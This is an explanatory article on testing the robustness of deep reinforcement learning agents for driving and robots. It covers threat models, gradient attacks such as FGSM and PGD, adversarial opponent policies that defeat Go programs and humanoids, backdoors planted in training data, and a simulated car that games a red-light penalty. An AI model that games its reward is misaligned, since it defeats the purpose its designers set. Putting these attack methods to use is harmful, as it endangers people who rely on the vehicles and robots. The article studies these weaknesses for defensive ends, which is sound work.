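# Testing the robustness of deep reinforcement learning agents in driving and robotics

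## What is a deep reinforcement learning agent, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The learner, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward based on the result, and adjusts its network so that behaviour that earns high rewards becomes more likely. The method became famous through games, especially Go. Engineers now also use it to train networks that steer cars and control robots, mostly in simulation and lately on real machines. An agent that does well under ordinary conditions can still fail when a sensor is slightly off or the road is slippery. An agent is robust to the extent that it keeps performing well under such disturbances.

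### The loop, seen in a lane change

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a simulator in which a car makes a decision ten times a second. The car might, for example, have to move into the left lane before a junction. At each decision it receives an *observation*, which is a list of numbers that includes its own speed and size, its distance from the lane centre, the next two waypoints on its route, and the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects. It responds with an *action*, which combines one of seven accelerations with one of thirteen steering angles. The simulator then calculates the next *state*, which is the arrangement of vehicles and their speeds a tenth of a second later, and gives the car a *reward*, which is a single number.

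The rewards define what counts as good driving. Here a car earns 0.25 for reaching a waypoint, and a collision subtracts up to 1 + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second. A crash at 15 m/s can subtract 2.5. An episode has at most eight waypoints, worth 2.0 together, so one crash during a lane change can outweigh everything the car could earn for following its route. Smaller terms penalise harsh acceleration and reward staying near the lane centre. Nobody tells the car to check the gap behind it, so if it learns to, that is because cutting in front of faster vehicles tended to end in the large penalty.

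The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, written π. The *return* is the total reward an agent collects in one episode. Researchers usually discount it: a reward t steps in the future counts only γᵗ as much as one now, where the *discount factor* γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision five seconds ahead weighs about 60% as much as an immediate one. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

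J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where R is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ and arriving in sₜ₊₁, and E is the average over everything that chance may bring. The standard name for this arrangement of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities is a Markov decision process.

Three training algorithms account for most robustness tests:

- DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the return that each action on a short list would bring, and takes the action with the highest estimate.
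- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and clips its objective to discourage large changes in any one update.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns a policy and a value estimate together, reuses old experience, and adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action somewhat random.

### From small controllers to large robot models

Much of the theory of robustness was developed on small control networks that play video games or move simulated bodies. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses ten environments of this kind, from Atari games to continuous control tasks. These networks take little compute to train and attack, so researchers can test them thoroughly, but it is unclear how far the findings apply to larger systems.

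In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a driving policy with six million parameters in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy learned through *self-play*, in which up to 150 road users in each simulated world ran copies of the same policy, with driving styles ranging from cautious to reckless. One training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres and took less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Training used no human driving data and no camera images, since the simulator supplies ready-made lists of vehicles and lane points.

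Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are far bigger. Most recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026). A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot or vehicle actions, often several at once. It is built from a model already trained on images and text from the web.

VLAs usually begin with *imitation learning*, which needs no reward. People steer the robot by remote control, and training then reduces the difference between the network's predicted actions and the recorded ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the formal version. In reinforcement learning, the network instead tries actions and learns from scores given to the outcomes. The difference matters for robustness because imitation training includes few of the network's own mistakes, so the network learns little about recovering from them. It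 can also do no better than the people it imitates. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reported that the vast majority of VLAs still used imitation learning in mid-2025.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) shows how reinforcement learning can be applied to a VLA after pretraining. Researchers at Physical Intelligence let the VLA attempt real tasks, labelled each attempt by its outcome, and sometimes took over to correct it. A second network learned to predict how far the robot was from success, and an action counted as good if this prediction then improved more than expected. The VLA then trained on all the data, with an extra input that marked which actions were good. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate.

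Developers of driving agents can follow the same order. NVIDIA provides software that takes a model trained on logs of expert driving and refines it by reinforcement learning in *closed loop*, meaning that the car's actions change what it observes next. Developers can also combine the two kinds of learning. The 2026 paper *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* applies self-play to camera-based driving but trains with DAgger, an imitation method in which the learner drives and an expert supplies the right action for the situations it gets into.

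### Which deployed machines use it

Waymo is the clearest example of reinforcement learning in driverless cars. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a training loop in which the driving model receives rewards and penalties in simulation. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) reports that the separate onboard system that checks each planned trajectory also draws on reinforcement learning. By August 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human at the wheel. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes training by self-play.

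Tesla confirms less, but in its release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), reprinted by Electrek, it credits an upgraded reinforcement learning stage with improvements in many driving scenarios. The system still requires an attentive driver. Other parts of the notes, which appear in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update*, mention harder training examples and added rewards for handling small animals. In robotics, Amin and colleagues report that their model assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory and made espresso for 13 hours straight. These were working trials by the developer, not a product that customers were using.

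These accounts establish that reinforcement learning was used but give very little other detail. Neither Waymo post names the algorithm, the reward terms or how much of the final behaviour comes from this stage. Results can be just as hard to interpret. Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla claimed a 25-fold drop in critical interventions without giving the baseline. In robotics, Kadam and Parsa found that a large share of VLA papers describe their training data in incompatible units or give no quantity at all. To search for a policy's worst case, an outsider generally needs the network itself, or at least needs to be able to query it many times. Published evidence on robustness therefore comes largely from models that researchers trained themselves or could download.

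### A formal definition

In the lane-change example, the nearest car in the left lane is 12 metres behind, but a sensor error places it at 15. The policy acts on the reported distance, while the true distance determines whether the cars collide. Zhang and colleagues formalise this difference in the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, which adds an adversary, a function h that replaces the true state s with h(s) before the agent sees it. The environment still evolves from s. Ordinary models of sensor noise assign fixed probabilities to each error, so they cannot represent errors that always occur where they do the most harm.

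An adversary without limits could make any task hopeless, so the model confines it. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the limit as

h(s) ∈ B_ε(s) = { x : ‖s − x‖∞ ≤ ε }.

A perturbation can change each number in the observation by at most ε, the *perturbation budget*. It can change all of them at once, and again at the next step. A driving observation mixes metres, angles and speeds, so a single ε makes sense only after rescaling.

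Among the permitted adversaries, some h* lowers the return the most. The policy combined with h* behaves like a different and worse policy, π^wc, which in state s does what π would do in h*(s). The quantity of interest is the gap

J(π) − J(π^wc)

between *nominal performance*, with nothing disturbed, and *worst-case return*. Finding h* for a real network is hard, and a failed search proves little. The gap also needs J(π) beside it, since a car that never leaves its parking space has a gap of zero.

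In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy that always picks the same action in the same state is at least as good as any other. Zhang and colleagues show that this no longer holds when an adversary can falsify the agent's observations. In a toy problem with three states, the policy that is best without the adversary gets no reward once the adversary makes the states look like one another. A policy that acts at random still gets some reward because it ignores the observations. In some problems no policy is best from every starting state, so a designer has to choose which starting states to favor.

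How large can the gap get? Andam and colleagues, correcting a constant in the earlier work, prove that

J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ [2·R_max / (1 − γ)²] · E[D_TV].

R_max is the largest possible size of a reward or penalty. D_TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the perturbation shifts the policy's action probabilities. It is 0 if they stay the same and 1 if they no longer overlap. The average is over the states the undisturbed policy visits. The bound is the reasoning behind training methods that keep a policy's output steady under small changes of input, but it is weak as a numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.99, its leading factor is 20,000·R_max, while two returns can differ by at most 200·R_max, so the bound is uninformative until the average distance falls below 0.01.

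### Where disturbance can enter

The budget ε is one part of the *threat model*, which specifies what may be disturbed, by how much, when, and with what knowledge of the agent. Zhang and colleagues let an adversary change only the agent's observations. It can do so at every step, and its choice depends only on the current state. Their attacks are "white-box", meaning the attacker can read the network's weights. Changing any of these conditions changes the worst-case return, so robustness figures with different threat models are not comparable.

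Other threat models disturb something other than the agent's observations. In a *robust* Markov decision process, the agent sees the true state, but the physics changes to its disadvantage. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes disturbed observations and changed physics from disturbed actions and from tampering with rewards during training. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, adds backdoors, which are behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later sets off with a chosen trigger.

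| Entry point | Driving example | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A GPS error shifts the car's estimated position | Altered pixels mislead a humanoid's object recognition |
| Action | The steering turns up to 10% more or less than the policy commands | A late chunk of actions clashes with the one in progress, and the arm jerks |
| Physics | Tyre grip differs from one vehicle to the next | A limb is heavier than its simulated counterpart |
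| Other agents | An oncoming driver fails to yield | A person steps into the robot's path |
| Reward | The red-light penalty covers one lane, and cars learn to go round it | An operator marks a failed attempt as a success |
| Training data | Planted images teach the network to overlook stop signs with a certain sticker | Poisoned demonstrations make the arm misbehave when a chosen object is in view |

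The steering, grip and red-light cases come from the simulator of Sisask and colleagues. In the red-light case, the agent learned during training to exploit a flaw in the designers' penalty, with no attacker involved.

### Three properties that share a name

People use "robust" to mean at least three different things. Robustness to an adversary concerns J(π^wc), the result under the most harmful disturbance that the threat model allows. Robustness to natural variation concerns the result when disturbances such as rain, worn tyres and ordinary sensor noise occur as often as they really do. Generalisation to new tasks concerns whether, for example, a robot that has learned to fold shirts can also pack boxes, and it need not involve any disturbance.

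An agent that performs well in the worst case also performs well on average under natural variation within the same limits, because an average cannot be lower than the minimum, but a good average does not guarantee a good worst case. Training on varied conditions, known as *domain randomisation*, mainly addresses natural variation, where it can make a decisive difference. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car slightly different steering and acceleration responses and hid the values from the policy. Without that step, their models made no meaningful progress when transferred to CARLA, a simulator with more complicated vehicle dynamics.

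The best-known figure in this area is evidence for some kinds of robustness but not others. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. The simulator added random noise to the vehicles' states and movements, so the figure is good evidence about that kind of natural variation. But the noise was not chosen to cause crashes, and the surrounding traffic ran the same policy. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work well among copies of a policy but are incompatible with people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy also performed well on benchmarks built from real city maps and recorded traffic that it had never trained on, which shows that it generalised to new places on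 the same task.

The boundary between a perturbation and a new task is harder to draw for VLAs. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Moving a cup ten centimetres to the left could count as a perturbation or a new task, depending on what the tester decided to hold fixed. Readers can't interpret the success rate in a test report unless the report states that choice.

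## Why can a small disturbance make a trained policy fail?

A policy can do well in thousands of episodes and then fail because a few sensor readings are slightly off. There are four main causes. A neural network can turn many tiny input errors into a large change in its output. A slightly wrong action can put the agent in a worse position for its next decision, so errors grow. A disturbance can carry the agent into states it rarely encountered in training. The reward may also omit something the designers wanted, such as a safety margin. Several of these causes can contribute to the same crash, but they need different fixes.

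### Small errors that add up

Suppose a car decides whether to brake by computing a score from 25 sensor readings. It multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results, and brakes if the total is positive. An attacker can change every reading by at most ε. The most harmful choice is to shift each one by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. None of the shifts cancel, so the score changes by

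ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

With 25 weights of 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the disturbance can lower the score by 25 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25. A car with a score of 0.2 would then no longer brake, although no reading changed by more than 0.05.

Random noise of the same size does much less, because most of it cancels. Noise spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 has a standard deviation of 0.05/√3, or about 0.029. The variances of independent errors add, so the noise in the score has a standard deviation of √25 × 0.2 × 0.029, which is also about 0.029. The worst case is almost nine times as large. For n inputs with equal weights w, the ratio is

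nwε ÷ (√n · wε/√3) = √(3n).

The weight and the budget cancel, so the ratio depends only on the number of inputs. It is 8.7 with 25 inputs and would be about 290 with the 28,224 pixel values that a typical Atari policy takes in. Unequal weights make the ratio smaller, but a policy with many inputs can still pass every random-noise test and perform very badly in the worst case.

Over short distances, many real networks behave almost linearly. The *fast gradient sign method* exploits this by computing how the network's output changes with each input, then shifting every input by ε in the harmful direction. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used it to show for the first time that small input changes can defeat a trained reinforcement learning policy. They trained policies on four Atari games with three algorithms, DQN, TRPO and A3C. In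 many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more.

That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame in that format would erase the change. The attacker would have to write directly to the network's input. The experiment shows how sensitive the networks were, but not that anyone could exploit this through a real camera. Large changes to a few pixels also worked, such as one that drew a fake ball below the real one in Pong. Perturbations computed on one policy often harmed another policy for the same game, even one trained with a different algorithm.

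Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, compared crafted perturbations with random noise in Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 hardly affected the agent, but crafted changes of 0.001 made it lose. They also altered an image step by step and recorded which action the network chose each time. The regions of images that led to each action were fragmented, so even a small change to the image could change the action.

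Limiting a policy's sensitivity makes it more robust, as we would expect if sensitivity is a cause of failure. A *Lipschitz bound* caps how much a network's output can change for a given change of input. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) reports that policies with small bounds withstood noise, physical disturbances and targeted attacks significantly better, but lost some performance. The kind of network also matters. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found deep networks more vulnerable to attack than radial basis function networks, an older and simpler design.

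But making the network less sensitive to small input changes doesn't prevent every failure. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* describes an agent on a grid that never reaches its goal because an adversary reports a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. A lookup table would fail in the same way, since the right move in one cell can be wrong in the next.

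### Errors that grow from step to step

An image classifier that makes a mistake can start afresh with the next image. A car has to continue from wherever its last action left it. Let e(t) be the car's distance in metres from its intended path, and suppose a disturbance adds one centimetre at every step:

e(t+1) = L·e(t) + 0.01, with e(0) = 0.

The policy and the car together shrink an existing error when the factor L is below 1 and enlarge it when L is above 1.

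| Step | L = 0.9 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 m | 0.16 m |
| 25 | 0.09 m | 0.98 m |
| 50 | 0.10 m | 11.6 m |

Suppose a disturbance adds one centimetre of error to a car's position at every step, and each step also multiplies the existing error by L. With L = 0.9, the error levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1 metres, or ten centimetres. With L = 1.1, it exceeds eleven metres by step 50, which is five seconds at ten decisions a second, and the car leaves the road. After the first second, the errors in the two cases differ by only nine centimetres, so a short test could easily miss the difference. With L = 1.1, even a single one-centimetre error at the first step grows to more than a metre by step 50.

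In a real car, L changes with the situation. A policy may correct an error on a straight road and amplify the same error on a bend, so the timing of a disturbance matters a great deal. Kos and Song found that perturbing every tenth frame of Pong, about 125 frames per episode, did little damage, but perturbing about 120 frames chosen because the agent was close to scoring was very effective.

How a policy learned also affects whether it can recover from mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability p at each of T steps. If it never recovers, a mistake spoils all the remaining steps, and the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly pT²/2. If it recovers within k steps, the expected number is roughly pkT. With p = 0.001, T = 200 and k = 5, about 20 steps are spoiled without recovery and 1 with it. Doubling the length of the task raises these numbers to about 80 and 2. *RobustVLA*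 (2025) uses this contrast, which comes from the theory of learning from fixed datasets, to explain its finding that disturbed actions harm VLAs more than disturbed inputs do. An agent that learns by acting can practise recovering, unlike a VLA that has only imitated recordings.

### States that training rarely reached

Training shapes a policy's behaviour in the states it visits and leaves its behaviour in other states more or less to chance. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows this with a simulated robot that shares a space with a person. The person's position is irrelevant to the robot's task, but the researchers found movements by the person that lowered the robot's reward. The effect disappeared when they trained the robot alongside people who covered more of the available space. They suggest, but have not proved, that the wider coverage explains the improvement,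 and they doubt that such coverage would be feasible in more complicated settings.

Dangerous states can be rare enough to escape long tests. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained 25 agents to cross a grid with obstacles. Each took about 120,000 actions in testing without a collision. The researchers then used a verification tool that checks whole regions of possible inputs instead of sampling points. It still found unsafe inputs for these agents, making up less than 0.1% of the input range. When the agents started near those inputs, they collided in about 1–2% of runs. In a more realistic task, where a simulated wheeled robot steers by laser distance readings, the collision rate rose from 1–2% to around 20%.

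These unsafe regions also moved during training, so checking one version of a network reveals little about the next. They differed even between networks trained identically except for their random starting weights. When Corsi and colleagues started other robots near the first robot's unsafe inputs, those robots collided no more than usual. This is consistent with the transfer that Huang and colleagues observed, because they transferred a way of altering images, while the robots shared only starting positions.

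### An opponent as the disturbance

An attacker can make a policy fail without tampering with its sensors, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). They took simulated humanoids that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, yet the runner falls over without being touched. The new blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the normal blocker.

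To find out why, the researchers blinded the runner by fixing its reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner beat the same adversary 99% of the time, but it lost 78% of episodes against the normal blocker, up from 47% before. So the adversary was winning by influencing what the runner observed, and the runner needed those same observations to compete against a normal opponent.

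Training the adversary found the strange situations that the runner's network couldn't handle. The network handled most others, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time in this game, although they won 30–50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. Yet random opponents made the activity inside the runner's network almost as unusual as the adversary did.

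The attack worked much better in sumo between humanoids, where the opponent's joint positions account for 24 inputs, than between four-legged "ants", where they account for 15. Gleave and colleagues take this as evidence that more inputs make a policy more vulnerable. The evidence is weak, because the ratio √(3n) rises only from 6.7 to 8.5 between 15 and 24 inputs, and a four-legged body is presumably harder to topple.

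Retraining the runner against the adversary cut that adversary's win rate to about 10%. But a new adversary won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, this time by lying down and tripping the runner.

Later work found the same weakness in far stronger agents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used an adversary that does not play Go well to win more than 97% of games against KataGo, a Go program well beyond human level. Human experts could learn the adversary's strategy and use it without a computer's help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. Training KataGo on positions from the attack stopped the original adversary completely, but that adversary won 92% of games once it was trained further. After nine rounds of attack and defence, a new adversary using less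 than 5% of the defender's computing budget still won 81% of games. Replacing the network with a transformer, a different architecture, did not remove the weakness either.

Tseng and colleagues therefore consider self-play a likely cause. An agent that only meets opponents who reason as it does may never explore the positions in which its reasoning fails. Gigaflow's driving policy also learned by self-play, so the Go results are a good reason to look for a comparable blind spot, though they don't show that it has one. In traffic, unlike in Go, one driver's loss is not another's gain. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews work that extends these attacks to games with this property, and to cooperative teams in which a few attackers sway the majority.

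### Rewards that leave something out

The robot in Corsi and colleagues' navigation task receives a reward of 1 for reaching its target and −1 for a collision. At every other step it receives a reward for getting closer to the target, minus a small time penalty. As long as the robot doesn't collide, passing a wall at one centimetre is rewarded as much as passing it at half a metre, and a detour takes longer. Training therefore favours the quickest route that avoids collisions under training conditions, which may pass so close to walls that a small error causes a collision. Corsi and colleagues varied the network and the training algorithm but not the reward, so it is unclear how much the lack of a reward for keeping away from walls contributed to the collisions.

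The same incentive exists in a lane change. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, waiting two seconds for a wider gap reduces the value of all later rewards by about 18%. If the reward penalises only collisions, a policy that moves into a narrow gap and never collides in simulation gets a higher return than one that waits. A sensor error of three metres is then enough to cause a crash.

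Training with disturbances can restore some of the margin, because near misses become collisions and the agent learns to avoid them, but it can't teach the agent a goal that the reward leaves out. The gap J(π) − J(π^wc) is calculated from the designers' reward, so a policy that exploits a flaw in that reward, like the cars that learned to evade the red-light penalty, can look perfectly robust.

### Are larger models more vulnerable?

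Many people assume that networks with more parameters are easier to fool. Corsi and colleagues call this a folklore belief, and the FullCycle paper on disturbed training also makes the claim. It tends to conflate the number of parameters with the number of inputs, and large models often have more of both.

There is a fairly strong argument that having many inputs makes a network more vulnerable to small disturbances. Engineers usually initialize a network's weights with a typical size of 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron, so that signals neither grow too large nor die out. (The weights of 0.2 in the braking example follow this rule, since 1/√25 = 0.2.) The worst-case shift is then ε · n · 1/√n = ε√n, which grows with the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*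 that this growth holds for many common architectures before training, almost regardless of their depth and width.

They also tested it on trained image classifiers. They enlarged images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds inputs but no information, and kept the number of parameters the same. Vulnerability rose with √n while accuracy did not change, so adding inputs can by itself make a classifier more vulnerable. Strong adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed examples, eventually removed the effect.

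Corsi and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the number of parameters affects reinforcement learning agents. They kept the number of inputs fixed, at 8 for the grid and 17 for the robot, and varied the size of the network. The table gives the average share of unsafe input values across the four best agents of each size.

| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Grid task | Robot navigation |
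|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 0.09% ± 0.04 | 1.69% ± 1.35 |
| 4 × 128 | 0.12% ± 0.01 | 2.14% ± 1.03 |
| 4 × 256 | 0.17% ± 0.03 | 2.52% ± 1.58 |
| 6 × 256 | 0.20% ± 0.03 | 4.59% ± 0.73 |

The averages rise with network size in both tasks, and Corsi and colleagues conclude that small networks may be preferable where safety is critical. In robot navigation, though, the spreads overlap so much that only the largest network starts to differ clearly from the others. The largest network has roughly 330,000 parameters, far fewer than Gigaflow's policy or a typical VLA. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) also cites work in which larger models were sometimes less robust and shrinking the deeper layers helped.

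Studies of much larger networks outside reinforcement learning give mixed results on whether size improves robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that across 36 image classifiers, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an attack success rate about 13 percentage points lower. But the larger models also tended to have more training data, and the attacks were fixed alterations, such as masks and style changes, that were not optimized to find each model's worst case. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that size alone did not reliably make language models more robust, though after adversarial training, larger models often coped better with kinds of attack they had not trained on. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes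 of a model that rates the quality of text and found that the middle one was generally the most robust.

None of these experiments settles how size affects the robustness of driving and robot policies. That would require comparing policies that range from thousands to billions of parameters but share the same inputs, training data and training method, and searching equally thoroughly for each one's worst case. The limited evidence on VLAs suggests that other design choices matter a lot. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) attributes differences in robustness between VLAs to architecture and training. In *RobustVLA*, two models built on the same vision-language network differed in robustness, apparently because they generate actions in different ways. Size alone is not a good reason to reject a large model or trust a small one.

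### A driving agent that sensor noise did not affect

Some agents barely react to disturbed sensors. *Robustness of RL-Based Autonomous Driving to Adversarial Inputs*, by He and Mori, tests a simple agent in TORCS, a car racing simulator. The agent chooses among five steering values: −0.5, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. When the car was off-centre in a turn, the researchers added errors of 0.1 or 0.3 to its angle and position readings, in the direction most likely to cause a crash. These attacks almost never succeeded.

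He and Mori attribute the agent's resistance to small disturbances to its coarse steering. An agent with only five steering options keeps choosing the same one until the disturbance is enough to make it switch. Coarse steering doesn't protect against attacks that change the action itself. When the researchers replaced the chosen steering value with a neighbouring one, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time, and 78% of the time with a trigger that fired more often.

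Coarse actions can't fully explain the agent's robustness, because the Atari policies that Huang and colleagues defeated also chose from a short list of actions. The number of inputs may matter more. He and Mori disturbed two kinds of reading, and with n = 2 the worst case is only about 2.4 times the standard deviation of random noise. They also fixed the errors in advance rather than searching for the ones that would hurt this agent most. They didn't say whether the agent used a neural network, and its learning method, Q-learning, doesn't require one. The experiment shows that not every reinforcement learning driver is fragile to sensor errors, but it doesn't show that five steering values would protect a camera-based network.

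### What adversarial training can leave behind

Ezgi Korkmaz argues in a series of papers on Atari agents that training a policy on perturbed observations, the obvious remedy for input sensitivity, partly shifts the sensitivity to different disturbances. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared ordinary agents with agents trained by Zhang and colleagues' robust method, which aims to protect against changes of up to one brightness level per pixel. Korkmaz still found changes within that limit that altered the robust agents' decisions. These changes tended to be smoother and spread over larger areas of the image than those that worked on ordinary agents.

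She also set pixels to zero one at a time and recorded how much worse the resulting action was by the agent's own estimate. In the game RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was sensitive to several rows of pixels in a part of the screen it can never visit. The robust agent was instead sensitive to a column elsewhere, so robust training had removed some irrational sensitivities and created others.

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested changes that require no knowledge of the network, such as brightening, blurring, shifting or slightly rotating the image. These could be as damaging as a crafted attack. In the game BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees cut the average score to 2, while the crafted attack left it at 15. Agents with robust training were more vulnerable to several such changes than ordinary agents. *Detecting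 Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) reports that the two kinds of agent share some weaknesses, so an attacker can fool a robustly trained agent without access to its network.

The comparison is a little unfair because robust training is meant to protect only against changes up to a set size. The training covered changes of one level per pixel, while one of the brightness changes in Pong multiplied each pixel by 1.7 and added 40 levels. But a driving agent at dusk or a robot with a knocked camera faces changes of this kind, so a policy that passes a test with small pixel changes still needs separate tests for changes in light and camera position. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports a finding by Korkmaz that agents trained on different games share similar harmful directions, which suggests that their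 networks are approximately linear in the way the braking example assumes.

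## How is the worst case found, and how hard must one search?

No tester can try every adversary that the threat model permits, so in practice testers run a number of attacks and record the lowest return they see. For any permitted adversary h,

J(π^wc) ≤ J(π∘h),

where π∘h is the policy acting on observations that h has altered. Suppose a policy earns 100 when nothing disturbs it. An attack that cuts this to 30 proves that the worst case is 30 or lower. An attack that leaves it at 95 proves only that the worst case is 95 or lower, and a better attack might still bring it to zero. Attacks can only set an upper limit on worst-case return. A lower limit takes a certificate.

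A failed attack is therefore evidence of a policy's robustness only if the attack would probably have found a weakness had there been one. Attacks differ enormously in how likely they are to do so. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, tested attacks on an undefended policy for HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged body in the physics simulator MuJoCo that earns reward mainly for running forward. Each attack could change each of the policy's 17 input readings by up to 0.15.

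| Attack | What the attacker needs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7,117 |
| Random noise | Nothing | 5,486 |
| Maximal action difference (MAD) | The network's weights | 1,836 |
| Robust Sarsa | The weights and many runs of the agent | 489 |
| PA-AD | The weights and many runs of the agent | −356 |
| SA-RL | Many runs of the agent, with control of its inputs | −660 |

A tester who tried nothing stronger than random noise would report a loss of 23%. With the same budget, the learned attackers at the bottom of the table kept the body from making any forward progress.

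### Noise and gradients

Random noise needs no knowledge of the agent and no optimisation, and its errors mostly cancel out. In *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Wang (2022) found that both ordinary and specially hardened Atari policies withstood random changes to the image, but three gradient attacks with the same budget almost disabled the ordinary ones.

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) that Huang and colleagues used. As a formula, it is

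s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛL(s)).

L is a loss that rises as the policy's choice gets worse, for example as the probability of its preferred action falls. The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient ∇ₛL, the slope of L with respect to each input, but computes it only once per observation.

FGSM fails when the network is not close to linear within the budget. For example, suppose a single input x starts at 0, the loss is L(x) = 3x − 20x², and ε = 0.15. The gradient at 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to x = 0.15, where the loss is 0, the same as at the start. The loss is highest halfway there, at x = 0.075.

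*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) avoids this by taking several smaller steps of size β and recomputing the gradient after each:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + β · sign(∇L(xᵢ)) ).

Proj moves any input outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range. In the example, steps of 0.03 move x to 0.06, after which it alternates between 0.06 and 0.09, where the loss is within 5% of its maximum. FGSM is the special case with a single step of size ε from the true observation.

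Wang starts PGD from a random point within the budget, which matters for some losses. The MAD attack, by Zhang and colleagues, looks for the perturbation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most. At the true observation the change is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and the search can't start without a random push. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the released code for a related training method scaled this push down by mistake, so the search for harmful inputs hardly moved early in training. Later projects that built on this code inherited the error. Such a bug is easy to miss in a test because a search that doesn't move gives the same result as one that finds no weakness.

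More steps don't help if the attack is optimising the wrong thing. Liang and colleagues increased PGD from 10 to 50 steps against hardened Atari agents, and the scores fell no further. A large change of action may be harmless, while a small one at the edge of a drop may be fatal. An attacker can use a *critic*, a network that predicts the return after each action, to tell these cases apart. The version that Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use on HalfCheetah is

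s̃ = s − ε · g/‖g‖₂,

where g is the gradient of the predicted return Q(s, π(s̃)) with respect to the altered observation. The critic sees the true state and the policy sees the altered one, so the attack pushes the policy towards the action with the worst predicted result. Here ε limits the overall length of the change instead of each input separately.

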